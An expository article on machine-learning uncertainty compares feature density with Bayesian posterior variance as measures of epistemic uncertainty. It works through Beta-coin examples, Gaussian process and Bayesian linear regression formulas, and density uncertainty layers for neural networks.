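# Feature density and Bayesian posterior variance as measures of what a model does not know

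## Two ways to measure a model's lack of knowledge

Feature density and Bayesian posterior variance are two measures of how little a machine-learning model knows about an input. Both are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. The rest of a model's uncertainty is aleatoric, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and would remain however many examples the model had. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Somebody who speaks no Swahili might put the chances at one half both that the coin will land heads and that "kichwa" means head rather than tail. They could learn from a dictionary that "kichwa" means head, but they have no similar way to find out how the coin will land.

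The boundary between irreducible noise and missing information depends on how the input is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when each input is a single measurement, so some predictions look irreducibly noisy. Adding a second measurement separates the classes, which shows that the apparent noise came from missing information.

A neural network builds its own description of its input. In an image classifier, most of the layers usually turn the image x into a vector of numbers z, called the features, and the last layer turns z into a score for each class. The layers that produce z are called the feature map, or encoder. Feature density is the value at z of a probability density fitted to the features of the training data. It is high when many training examples have features close to z, and low when few or none do.

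Posterior variance measures how widely the functions that remain plausible after training differ at an input x. To compute it, one starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the functions that might have produced the data, and updates it on the training examples by Bayes' rule. The example of a single coin shows why one would expect posterior variance to be related to feature density.

### Counting tosses of one coin

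Let θ be the unknown probability that a coin lands heads. The usual prior for θ is a Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a₁ for heads and a₂ for tails. After h heads and t tails, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters a₁ + h and a₂ + t. The prior parameters therefore act like counts of earlier tosses, and statisticians call them pseudo-counts. The Dirichlet distribution extends this to more than two outcomes. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, write its update as β_k = α_k + N_k, where α_k and β_k are the prior and posterior parameters for class k and N_k is the number of observations of that class.

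Write a₀ for the sum of all the parameters after the update, and p for the posterior mean of one outcome's probability, which is that outcome's parameter divided by a₀. The posterior variance of that probability is

p(1 − p) / (a₀ + 1).

Suppose that a₁ = a₂ = 1, which makes every value of θ equally likely under the prior, and that exactly half of the tosses land heads.

| Tosses | Total count a₀ | Posterior mean of θ | Posterior variance | Standard deviation |
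|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.289 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.0192 | 0.139 |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 0.5 | 0.00025 | 0.016 |

The predicted chance of heads is one half in every row, but the posterior variance distinguishes a coin nobody has tossed from one that a thousand tosses have shown to be nearly fair. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) sets out the standard way to divide a prediction's total variance into two parts. The aleatoric part is the noise averaged over the plausible models, and the epistemic part is the variance of those models' mean predictions. For the next toss, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the total is 0.25 in all three rows. Before any toss, 0.083 of it is epistemic and 0.167 is aleatoric. After a thousand tosses, practically all of it is aleatoric.

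A larger count can go with a larger variance when the outcomes differ, because the variance also depends on p. A coin that lands heads ten times out of ten has a posterior variance of 0.0059, while a coin with ten heads in twenty tosses has 0.0109, nearly twice the variance despite twice as many tosses. A single observation always increases the count, but it can also increase the variance. A prior with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 9, which expects heads one time in ten, has variance 0.0082, and one head raises it to 0.0124. For coins, then, counts and variances are sure to give the same ranking only among coins with the same p. This mismatch arises even without a neural network.

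### When no input comes twice

Every toss of a coin gives information about the same unknown, θ. But a network that processes photographs or sensor data has, in effect, a different unknown at every input, and the same input almost never occurs twice. Counting how often each exact input had been observed would therefore give zero for nearly all possible inputs.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* deals with this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and rarely returns to exactly the same state. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a pseudo-count that comes from a probability model of the states. Suppose the model gives state x the probability ρ, and gives it ρ′ after one more sighting of x. Treat these as the fractions N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), so that one more sighting adds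 exactly one to the count, and solve for N:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If observing x once more raises the model's probability for x from 0.0100 to 0.0198, x has a pseudo-count of about one out of a hundred. If the model generalizes across states, the pseudo-counts do too, so a state that has never occurred can have a pseudo-count above zero because similar states have occurred.

Density estimation and Bayesian inference differ in how they determine how much a similar example counts. A density estimate uses only the locations of the inputs, not the labels or any assumption about how quickly the right answer changes from one input to another (though labels do shape the features if the density is in feature space). In Bayesian inference, the prior over functions determines how much the example counts. If the prior makes the function's values at two inputs strongly correlated, an observation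 at one removes much of the variance at the other. Under a prior that favours rapidly varying functions, the same observation barely reduces the variance a short distance away. Gaussian processes, the subject of the next section, give an explicit formula for this effect.

Several researchers have argued that low density means high epistemic uncertainty. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, equated epistemic uncertainty with the surprise of a feature vector, −log p(z). They preferred features to raw inputs because the density of an input x does not depend on the trained network and includes every detail of the image that is irrelevant to the task.

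In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) started from the premise that epistemic uncertainty should be high at an input the model has not seen and should fall once that input joins the training set. Feature density does the opposite, since a new example raises the density at its own location. They therefore used low feature density as a stand-in for high epistemic uncertainty, provided that the feature map keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) stated the view most directly. They factored the density of a labelled example into p(y | x) · p(x), and attributed aleatoric uncertainty to the first factor and epistemic uncertainty to the second.

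Mukhoti and colleagues argue that uncertainty should fall as feature density rises, but they don't specify by how much.

On the Bayesian view, Hüllermeier and Waegeman write, the posterior distribution over hypotheses represents the learner's state of knowledge, and the more concentrated it is, the less uncertain the learner is. Each hypothesis makes a prediction at a given input, and the spread of those predictions is the epistemic uncertainty. In regression, the usual measure of spread is the variance, which *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) derives from squared-error loss. In classification, many researchers instead use mutual information, which measures how much seeing the label is expected to reveal about the model's parameters.

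These are different quantities with the same name, and they can give very different results. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed a coin-like probability down to exactly 0 or exactly 1 and cannot tell which. People who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among models would say it is at its maximum here. The variance is also at its maximum if the two values are equally likely, at 0.25, three times that of the uniform prior in the table. People who define epistemic uncertainty by how many models are still possible would say it is close to zero, since only two remain. A density estimate gives neither result, because it depends on how much training data lay near this input compared with elsewhere.

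Park and Blei (2023), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, tried to combine the two views. They proposed that a model's predictive variance should follow the density of its training inputs, and they built network layers that meet this criterion. They started from Bayesian linear regression, where this relationship already holds.

Posterior variance is the more principled of the two measures, but Jiménez and colleagues point out that it misses any error the plausible models share, because it measures how much the models disagree rather than how far they are from the truth. They trained an ensemble of networks on a synthetic curve that oscillates quickly and almost without noise at the left end, and is smooth but noisy at the right. On the left, the networks missed the curve in the same way, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed low and the error appeared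 as aleatoric noise that did not exist. The training inputs are also sparser on the left, so a density score would probably have flagged the region. But that score depends only on where the inputs lie, and it would have been the same if the curve there had been a straight line.

### Agreement in order, in value and in rate

Whether density can replace posterior variance depends on what one wants the number for, and it helps to separate three kinds of agreement.

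- The measures agree in order if they rank inputs alike: whenever one input has a lower density than another, it also has a higher posterior variance.
- They agree in value if a known formula turns one number into the other.
- They agree in rate if they shrink equally fast as data accumulate. (For density the comparison is with some decreasing function of it, such as one over a count.)

A change of units shows how order can survive without value. Double every feature in a ten-dimensional feature space, and the density at every point drops by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. No ranking changes. This is one reason why, as Kirchhof and colleagues note, density has no natural maximum or minimum that could mark complete ignorance or complete knowledge. Posterior variance does have a scale, that of the predicted quantity: if a model predicts a distance in metres, the standard deviation is in metres too.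 (Order is not safe under every change of features either. A transformation that stretches some regions more than others can reverse the ranking of two densities.)

Feature density also doesn't measure how much data the model has seen, because a probability density integrates to one whether it is estimated from a hundred examples or a million. Doubling the training set with more data from the same source, while holding the feature map fixed, hardly changes a good density estimate. By contrast, if a coin has already been tossed many times, doubling the number of tosses cuts the posterior variance of its probability of heads by about half. To get a quantity that behaves like a count, one has to multiply the density by the number of examples and by the volume of the neighbourhood in which they are counted.

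Mukhoti and colleagues found that feature density rose when they trained on larger portions of a dataset of handwritten digits, while their measure of aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly level. But they trained a separate network on each portion, so the features changed along with the amount of data, and the rise is only weak evidence that density tracks the number of examples. Some methods also limit how large a count of evidence can grow. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) uses the Beta variance to decide when a language-model agent should seek feedback on a claim, and it shrinks the old counts by a constant factor before adding each new piece of evidence. With a factor of 0.99, the total levels off at 100, so the variance for an evenly disputed claim does not fall below about 0.0025.

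Many uses of these measures depend only on how they rank inputs. Someone choosing the thousand least familiar images in a collection for people to label can sort by either measure. The standard test of whether unfamiliar images score higher than familiar ones also depends only on rank, as do some thresholds. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz describe the common practice of declining to classify any input whose uncertainty score is above the 95th percentile of scores on a validation set. Replacing the score with its logarithm or square root changes none of these decisions.

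A threshold fixed in advance may be in physical units. For example, a vehicle might have to hand over control when the standard deviation of its estimated distance to an obstacle exceeds half a metre. Density can be used in this rule only if a formula converts it to metres. A system that combines an uncertainty score with other numbers may also need a conversion. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz warn that the score may be in different units from the classifier's outputs, and they fit an extra function to convert it.

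Designers of agents that ask for help tend to avoid the problem with relative thresholds. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel et al., 2026) calls fixed thresholds impractical because the size of the uncertainties is unknown beforehand and changes as the agent learns. The paper's simulated car requests expert advice when its uncertainty exceeds a set percentile of recent values. *When to ASK* (2026), whose agent consults a language model, sets the threshold from the uncertainties observed during training.

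However, a percentile of recent values flags roughly the same share of situations whether the agent knows little or a great deal, so it cannot show when the agent has learned enough to stop asking for advice. (Abouelazm and colleagues limit the requests by other means, including a budget and a waiting period after each spell of advice.) An agent that should ask less as it learns needs a threshold with a fixed meaning. This requires the measures to agree in value, and the threshold will keep its meaning as data accumulate only if they also agree in rate.

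## How a Gaussian process's variance falls near training data

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For regression with Gaussian noise, Bayes' rule gives an exact formula for the posterior variance at every input. The formula shows how much the training examples lower the variance depending on their positions, and it can be rearranged to convert a variance into a number of observations.

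### From prior covariance to posterior variance

The rule behind the formula can be seen with just two quantities. *Introduction to Gaussian Processes*, a set of talk notes, uses the example of men's heights and weights, where weight has a standard deviation of 6 kg and so a variance of 36. If height and weight have a correlation of 0.5, learning a man's height lowers the variance of his weight to 36 × (1 − 0.5²) = 27. The variance is 27 whatever his height, although taller men have a higher expected weight. In general, if two jointly Gaussian quantities have variances k₁₁ and k₂₂ and covariance k₁₂, observing the first leaves the second with variance k₂₂ − k₁₂²/k₁₁.

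In a Gaussian process, the quantities are the function's values at different inputs, and the kernel k(x, x′) gives the prior covariance between f(x) and f(x′). A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

Here σ² is the prior variance, which is the same at every input, and ℓ is the length scale, roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. The training data are n inputs with one label each, and each label is the function's value plus independent noise of variance s². The posterior variance at x is

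v(x) = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k*.

The first term, k(x, x), is the prior variance. The vector k* lists the prior covariances between f(x) and the function's value at each training input. If x is far from all the training inputs, the entries of k* are close to zero and the variance stays near its prior value. K is the n × n matrix of prior covariances among the training inputs, and s²I adds the noise variance to its diagonal because the labels are noisy. Multiplying by the inverse of K + s²I gives less weight to noisy labels and to labels that largely repeat one another. The variance of the next label at x is v(x) + s². Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat s² as the aleatoric part and v(x) as the epistemic part.

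The formula for the posterior variance does not include the observed labels. Rasmussen and Williams note in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006) that this is a property of the Gaussian distribution. If the kernel and the noise variance are fixed, the same training inputs give the same posterior variance whether the labels form a smooth curve or jump about. Feature density with a fixed feature map doesn't depend on the labels either.

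In a Gaussian process with Gaussian noise, no observation can raise the posterior variance at any input. Rasmussen and Williams set the proof as an exercise and warn that the result does not hold for other models in general. For example, one surprising toss can raise the posterior variance of a coin's probability of heads, although the variance falls on average if the model is right, as *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) notes.

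Because the variance doesn't depend directly on the labels, someone can work out where to measure before seeing any results. *Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL* (2026) uses the variance to choose which examples people should annotate for a system that turns questions into database queries. According to the paper, labels can affect these choices only indirectly, through kernel settings and noise estimates that are refitted between rounds. Such refitting is common. The usual method is to choose the settings that maximize the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed labels averaged over all the functions in the prior (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*).

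### One observation

Take a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1 and prior variance 1, a noise variance of 0.1, and a single observation at 0. The matrix K + s²I is then just the number 1.1, and the covariance between f(x) and f(0) is exp(−x²/2), so

v(x) = 1 − exp(−x²) / 1.1.

At distance 0 from the observation, the variance is 0.091. Noise in the label keeps it above zero, and the information in the prior brings it slightly below the noise variance of 0.1. At distance 1 the variance is 0.666, so the observation removes about a third of the prior variance. At distance 3 it is 0.9999, so the observation has almost no effect.

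### Turning the variance into a count

Now suppose that all n observations are at x itself, and write k for the prior variance k(x, x). The average of the n labels contains everything they reveal about f(x), and its noise variance is s²/n. The formula for one observation therefore still applies, with s²/n in place of s²:

v = k − k² / (k + s²/n) = ks² / (nk + s²).

Taking the reciprocal of both sides gives

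1/v = 1/k + n/s².

The reciprocal of a variance is called the precision. The prior supplies a precision of 1/k, and each observation adds another 1/s². Solving for n gives

n = s²(1/v − 1/k),

which recovers the true number of observations from the variance. In the example, ten observations at 0 bring the variance there down to 1/101, or about 0.0099, and the formula returns 0.1 × (101 − 1) = 10. When n is large, the variance is close to s²/n, so doubling the number of observations roughly halves it, as with the coin. The conversion is simpler than for a coin, though, because it does not require the outcomes.

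The same formula defines an effective count at any input, whether or not anyone has observed the function there. It is the number of observations at x itself that would leave the same variance as the actual data do. For the single observation at 0, it falls quickly with distance:

| Distance from the observation | Posterior variance | Effective count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.292 | 0.24 |
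| 1 | 0.666 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.983 | 0.0017 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.00001 |

An observation at distance 1 reduces the variance at a point as much as an observation at the point itself would if its noise variance were 2 instead of 0.1. It therefore adds about a twentieth as much precision (the inverse of variance) as an observation at the point with noise variance 0.1.

The effective count also depends on the noise. If the noise variance were 1, the same observation would have an effective count of 0.23 at distance 1, even though it would remove less of the variance there. This is because the count is relative to a local observation, whose value noise reduces even more. Converting between a variance and a count therefore requires both the prior variance and the noise variance.

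### How the kernel sets an observation's reach

The length scale determines how far an observation's information extends. With a length scale of 3 instead of 1, the observation at 0 lowers the variance at distance 1 to 0.187, and its effective count there is 0.44. With a length scale of 0.3, the variance at distance 1 is 0.99999 and the effective count is about one millionth. The training inputs are the same in all three cases, so their density is also the same.

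The kernel also determines how much the information from several observations overlaps. With a length scale of 1, one observation at 1 leaves a variance of 0.666 at 0. A second observation at 1 lowers this to just 0.650, because it only averages out some of the noise in the first. If the second observation is at −1 instead, the variance drops to 0.404. The function's values at −1 and 1 have a prior correlation of only 0.14, so the second label is mostly new information.

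The off-diagonal entries of K in the formula account for this overlap. If they were all zero, the total reduction in variance would be the sum of each observation's separate reduction. A simple density estimate has no equivalent of these entries. If it adds up identical symmetric bumps centered on the training inputs, its value at 0 is the same whether the two observations are both at 1 or one is at 1 and the other at −1.

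Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, showed how much a count of neighbours can guarantee by itself. Their result applies to kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs and decrease with it. If n training inputs lie within a distance r of x, then

v(x) ≤ k(0) − k(r)² / (k(0) + s²/n),

where k(r) is the kernel's value at distance r. The bound treats every neighbour as if it were at the full distance r and as if all of them were in the same place. For two observations within distance 1 it gives 0.650, which is exactly right when both are at 1 and far too high when they are on opposite sides. Ten observations within a distance of 0.5 guarantee a variance of at most 0.229, and ten within 0.1 guarantee at most 0.020.

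A larger radius takes in more neighbours, but the bound then assumes that each one reduces the variance by less. Including remote points can therefore loosen the bound, even though they cannot raise the variance itself. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023) leaves such points out of the calculation for this reason. Lederer and colleagues also proved that if the training inputs come from a distribution whose density is positive all around x, the variance at x goes to zero as data accumulate. For any finite data set, the variance still depends on the kernel, the noise and the arrangement of the points.

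Some designers choose a kernel for how it makes uncertainty return away from the data. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) study reinforcement-learning agents that seek out unfamiliar situations. On a small regression task, they compared an ensemble of ten networks with two networks that each had a random function built in as a prior. The ensemble and the network whose prior was an ordinary random network lost their uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of training data. The other network's prior approximated a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, and its uncertainty grew with distance from the data. The researchers recommend this kernel when the straight-line distance between inputs is a meaningful measure of similarity. It usually isn't a meaningful measure for raw photographs, since shifting an object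 by a few pixels can change a large share of the pixel values.

### The same variance from a fixed set of features

Bayesian linear regression on features leads to the same variance by a different route. Let φ(x) be a vector of d features, and suppose that the function is a weighted sum of them, f(x) = φ(x)ᵀw. The features are fixed in advance and only the weights w are unknown. Give each weight an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1/a, write b = 1/s² for the precision of the noise, and stack the feature vectors of the training examples as the rows of a matrix Φ. The posterior covariance matrix of the weights is then (aI + bΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, and the posterior variance of the function at x is

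v(x) = φᵀ(aI + bΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ,

where φ is short for φ(x).

The matrix ΦᵀΦ measures how far the training features extend in each direction of feature space. Let λ be the sum of the squared components of the training features along one of the matrix's principal directions. A unit feature vector in that direction has variance v = 1/(a + bλ), or equivalently 1/v = a + λ/s². This is the earlier counting formula with a in place of 1/k and λ in place of n.

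Suppose a = 1, b = 10, there are two features, and a hundred training examples all have the features (1, 0). At (1, 0) the variance is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, and the effective count is 100. At (0, 1) the variance is still 1, because the examples give no information about the second weight. But at (0.5, 0) the variance is 0.00025, a quarter of its value at (1, 0), although no example has those features. The function's value there is half its value at (1, 0), so any error is halved too. The effective count there is 400, because a direct observation at (0.5, 0) would have the same noise but only half the signal. (When the prior variance is the same everywhere, as it is for the squared-exponential kernel, the effective count never exceeds the number of observations.) A density fitted to these features would be highest at (1, 0), so the two measures would rank (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) differently.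 The next section shows how a Gaussian density can still determine this variance under the right conditions.

The feature formula and the kernel formula give the same variance if the kernel is k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′)/a. Rasmussen and Williams derive one from the other with a standard identity for inverting matrices. The kernel formula inverts an n × n matrix and the feature formula a d × d matrix, so with 50,000 training examples and 512 features, the feature formula takes far less computation. The squared-exponential kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, so it needs either the kernel formula or a finite approximation of the kind a later section describes for trained networks.

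### When the variance is right

*Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) describes the posterior variance at a point x as the average-case squared error there, from the Bayesian viewpoint. The average is over functions drawn from the posterior, so the variance matches the real average error only if the real function comes from the assumed prior.

Suppose the function has a length scale of 0.3, but the model assumes a length scale of 1. After one observation at 0 with label y, the model predicts 0.55y at distance 1 and gives a variance of 0.666. The true average squared error is 1.33, which is twice as large and exceeds the error of 1 from ignoring the observation and predicting zero. The label at 0 provides no evidence of the mistake, because a single label has the same distribution under every length scale. The variance also stays the same however improbable the label is. If y were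 10, more than nine standard deviations from the prior mean, the variance at 0 would still be 0.091.

With more labels, one can test the kernel against the data. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fitted models with length scales of 0.3 and 3, setting the other hyperparameters by maximizing the marginal likelihood. With the short length scale, the estimated noise fell to 0.00005 and the error bars widened rapidly away from each data point. With the long one, the estimated noise rose to 0.89 because the model treated much of the function's variation as noise. A wrong kernel can therefore lead to wrong estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and to counting one as the other. In this example, the marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the correct length scale.

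The posterior standard deviation can also bound the prediction error without treating the function as random. Every kernel has a space of functions with a norm, defined by the kernel, that measures how large and rough a function is. According to *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025), when the labels have no noise, the posterior standard deviation at x equals the largest error the prediction can make there for any function of norm one. If the true function has a norm of 5, the error is at most five standard deviations. But the bound applies only to functions in this space, and the norm of an unknown function is also unknown.

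More data cannot always correct the kernel either. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) considers two kernels that agree wherever training inputs fall but give the function different amplitudes at another input x. The training labels have the same distribution under both kernels, so they cannot show which kernel is right, however many there are. As data accumulate, the variance at x falls under each kernel, but the two predictions at x tend to move apart because each kernel scales the same evidence by its own amplitude. Young proves that the uncertainty from not knowing the kernel, measured by mutual information, grows with more such data. Reducing it requires labels from outside the region where the kernels agree.

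## When feature density determines the posterior variance

How much an example lowers the posterior variance around it depends on the kernel, so feature density can determine the variance only for certain kernels or in certain limits. In the cases below, the feature map is fixed in advance and only the function applied to the features is unknown.

### Bins

Suppose the features only mark which of several bins an input falls in. With five bins, the feature vector has a 1 for the input's bin and a 0 for each of the other four. A weighted sum of these features is constant within each bin, and the constants of different bins are independent under the prior. Each example is therefore a noisy observation of its bin's constant and gives no information about the other bins.

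In the variance formula for Bayesian linear regression, the matrix ΦᵀΦ becomes diagonal, with the bins' counts on the diagonal. The variance in a bin with n examples is therefore

v = 1 / (a + bn),

where 1/a is the prior variance and b = 1/s² is the precision of the noise. A histogram estimates the density in the same bin as p = n/(NV), where N is the total number of examples and V is the bin's volume (its width, if there is one dimension). Substituting n = NVp gives v = 1/(a + bNVp), so the histogram settles everything once a, b, N and V are known.

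Take a = 1, b = 10 and bins of equal width:

| Share of the examples in the bin | Variance with 100 examples | Variance with 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0020 | 0.0002 |
| 30% | 0.0033 | 0.0003 |
| 19% | 0.0052 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

The histogram density is the same in both columns, but the variance in the occupied bins falls about tenfold. If the bins are equal in size, density alone is enough to rank them by variance, but calculating the variance also requires N. If the bins differ in size, the ranking can be wrong. A bin of width 0.1 with 5 of the 100 examples has a higher density than a bin of width 1 with 30 of them, but its variance is also higher, at 0.020 against 0.0033.

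This case links posterior variance to the visit counts used in reinforcement learning. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) reward an agent for reaching states where a quadratic form in the state's features is large. Apart from a factor of s², that form is the posterior variance of Bayesian linear regression. They point out that if every state has its own bin, the reward is one over the number of times the agent has visited the state in the current episode, ignoring a small constant that acts as the prior.

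Their experiments also show how much the results depend on the choice of bins. On tasks from MiniHack, a suite of dungeon games, they tested a method that rewards an agent for each state it has not yet met in the episode. The observations included a clock, so no two were the same, and the method failed completely. Counting the agent's positions instead solved a task about crossing several rooms but not one about using a freezing item. Counting the game's text messages solved the freezing task but not the rooms task. The density over bins determined the count each time, but a count is useful only if the bins group states that are alike for the task.

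### Linear regression and the log density

Most features are not bins. For Bayesian linear regression on any fixed features, Park and Blei derive the posterior variance from the density of one particular Gaussian. Write z for an input's feature vector and let

Σ = (ΦᵀΦ + (a/b)I) / N.

This is the average of zzᵀ over the training examples, plus a small term from the prior. The matrix that the variance formula inverts is aI + bΦᵀΦ, which equals bNΣ. Its inverse is Σ⁻¹/(bN), so

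v = zᵀΣ⁻¹z / (bN) = (2s²/N) · E(z), with E(z) = ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z.

E(z) is called the energy of a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and it is the negative log density up to a constant. Since this density p is highest at zero, the constant drops out if one writes

v = (2s²/N) · (log p(0) − log p(z)).

Adding s² gives the predictive variance, which is therefore the noise plus a multiple of the energy.

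The preceding section's example confirms the formula. It has a hundred training examples at (1, 0), with a = 1 and b = 10, so Σ has 1.001 and 0.001 on its diagonal. The energy at (0, 1) is 500, and multiplying it by 2s²/N = 0.002 gives a variance of 1, the prior value. At (1, 0), the energy is 0.4995 and the variance is 0.001.

So the variance in linear regression is linear in the negative log density, while in the bins it is roughly proportional to the inverse of the density. These relationships diverge quickly as the density falls. Take 1,111 examples, a noise variance of 0.1 and a = 1, and let the bins hold 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 examples:

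| Density relative to its peak | Variance in the bins | Variance in linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 1/10 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 |
| 1/100 | 0.0099 | 0.0008 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.091 | 0.0012 |

Each tenfold fall in density multiplies the variance in the bins by about ten, but in linear regression it adds the same small amount to the variance. This is because a linear function has the same slope everywhere, so examples in a dense region also give information about sparse ones. Someone who measures epistemic uncertainty with −log p(z), as Postels and colleagues did, in effect assumes the relationship found in linear regression, while someone who uses 1/p(z) assumes the one found in the bins. Both measures give the same ranking, but a threshold or average computed from one will not apply to the other.

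The two relationships are consistent because they involve different densities. Bins are a special case of linear regression, so Park and Blei's identity holds for them too. The Gaussian fitted to the vectors of zeros and ones has an energy of about N/(2n) for a bin with n examples, and multiplying by 2s²/N gives 1/(a + bn) again. The same variance is linear in the log of that Gaussian's density and inverse in the histogram's density.

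The identity holds for this Gaussian even if it fits the features badly, but generally fails for a more accurate density estimate. The Gaussian can fit badly because it is centred at the origin instead of at the mean of the data. Suppose there are 101 examples with a single feature, whose mean is 5 and standard deviation is 1, and the prior is weak enough to ignore. With a noise variance of 0.1, the posterior variance at 5 is 0.00095. At 0, it is exactly zero, even though 0 is five standard deviations from the mean and far from every example, because multiplying a feature value of zero by any weight gives zero.

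Adding a constant feature, so that the function has an intercept, moves the centre to the mean. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves this for ordinary least squares, which has no prior on the weights, in terms of leverage. An example's leverage is the amount by which the fitted value there changes when its own label changes by one unit, and it equals the posterior variance divided by the noise variance. With an intercept, the leverage is

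h = 1/N + D²/(N − 1).

D is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations between features. D² is twice the energy of a Gaussian centred at the mean. The same algebra works for new inputs, so in the example the variance is now 0.00099 at 5 and 0.026 at 0, which is 26 times as much.

Even with an intercept, a linear model's posterior variance can be low where there are no data if the data form more than one cluster. With fifty examples at −3, fifty at 3, and the same noise, the feature mean is 0 and the variance there is 0.001, half its value at either cluster. A density estimate with two peaks would correctly give 0 a lower density than 3. The linear model's variance is still correct if the true function is a straight line, since two well-measured points determine the line between them, but it doesn't measure whether that assumption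 holds.

For classification, Park and Blei obtain a similar result with unequal weights. They use logistic regression, where the probability of a class is a fixed S-shaped function of the weighted sum of features, and approximate the posterior by a Gaussian. An example with predicted probability q then contributes to the matrix with weight q(1 − q). An example the model is unsure about (q = 0.5) has a weight of 0.25, and an example with q = 0.99 has a weight of 0.0099, so about 25 confident examples reduce the variance as much as one uncertain example with the same features. The labels now affect the variance because they determine the predicted probabilities. An ordinary density estimate counts every example equally, so it does not determine this variance, even if it is the right kind of Gaussian.

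### Networks built to follow a density

The identity doesn't hold in deep networks, so Park and Blei built it into the layers. Each of their density uncertainty layers computes the usual weighted sums of its inputs h and then adds random noise with variance γE(h) + β. E is the energy of a Gaussian fitted to that layer's inputs as the weights are trained. Each output has its own learned γ and β. Running the network several times with different noise gives a spread of predictions.

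In linear regression, the factor in front of the energy is 2s²/N, which fixes the size of the variance and its rate of decline. Here γ comes from training, so the design guarantees the ranking within each layer but not the rate of decline. For a whole network, Park and Blei prove only a lower bound. Under assumptions about the weights and activation functions, the output variance is at least some constant times the expected total energy of the layers. The bound prevents the variance from collapsing at unfamiliar inputs but doesn't rule out a large variance at familiar ones.

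They first tested the layers on the curve y = x³ plus noise, with training inputs between −4 and −2 and between 2 and 4. The other Bayesian approximations they tried had flat or collapsed uncertainty in the gap between these ranges, while the density uncertainty network was more uncertain there than near the data. A Gaussian centred at the origin and fitted to the raw inputs is densest in the middle of the gap, so the extra uncertainty must come from the second layer, whose Gaussian is fitted to nonlinear hidden features.

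The image classification experiments measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. With a small network on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, the layers had an error of 0.004, against 0.013 for the best competing method. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the error was 0.011 against 0.041. Most of the advantage disappeared with a much larger network, where the error was 0.010 against 0.011 on CIFAR-10 and 0.029 against 0.032 on CIFAR-100, although accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about a percentage point higher. The layers had the lowest error on six of nine regression datasets, but the results varied a lot between random splits of the smaller datasets.

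Park and Blei also tested whether the energies could separate the training classes from photographs of house numbers. They scored each image by the squared difference between its energy and the average energy of familiar images. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the probability that a random house number scored higher than a random familiar image was 0.80, against 0.68 for the best competitor. For CIFAR-10 it was 0.89 against 0.88, a difference well within the variation between runs. The competing methods used the highest predicted class probability. Park and Blei's score was not the predictive variance or the energy itself, and it also treated an unusually low energy, which means an unusually high density, as a sign of unfamiliarity. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about how well a variance that follows density detects unfamiliar images.

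### Reading the variance as a density model

The identity can also be used to learn about the density from the variance. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Gradient in Spaces of Random Projections*, Queißer, Tani and Steil (2025) use the posterior variance of a linear model to describe where the data lie. They pass each input through a layer of S-shaped units with fixed random weights, using many more units than the input has dimensions.

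With many random nonlinear units, an input can't get a low variance merely by having features near zero because, as Queißer and colleagues note, all feature vectors have nearly the same length. They also split the variance into contributions from the principal directions of the training features. A direction in which the training features hardly extend contributes almost nothing for familiar inputs, but a lot for an input that has a component along it. With too few random units, there may be no such direction for some unfamiliar inputs. In their demonstration with three units, the variance began to fall again as the input moved further from the data.

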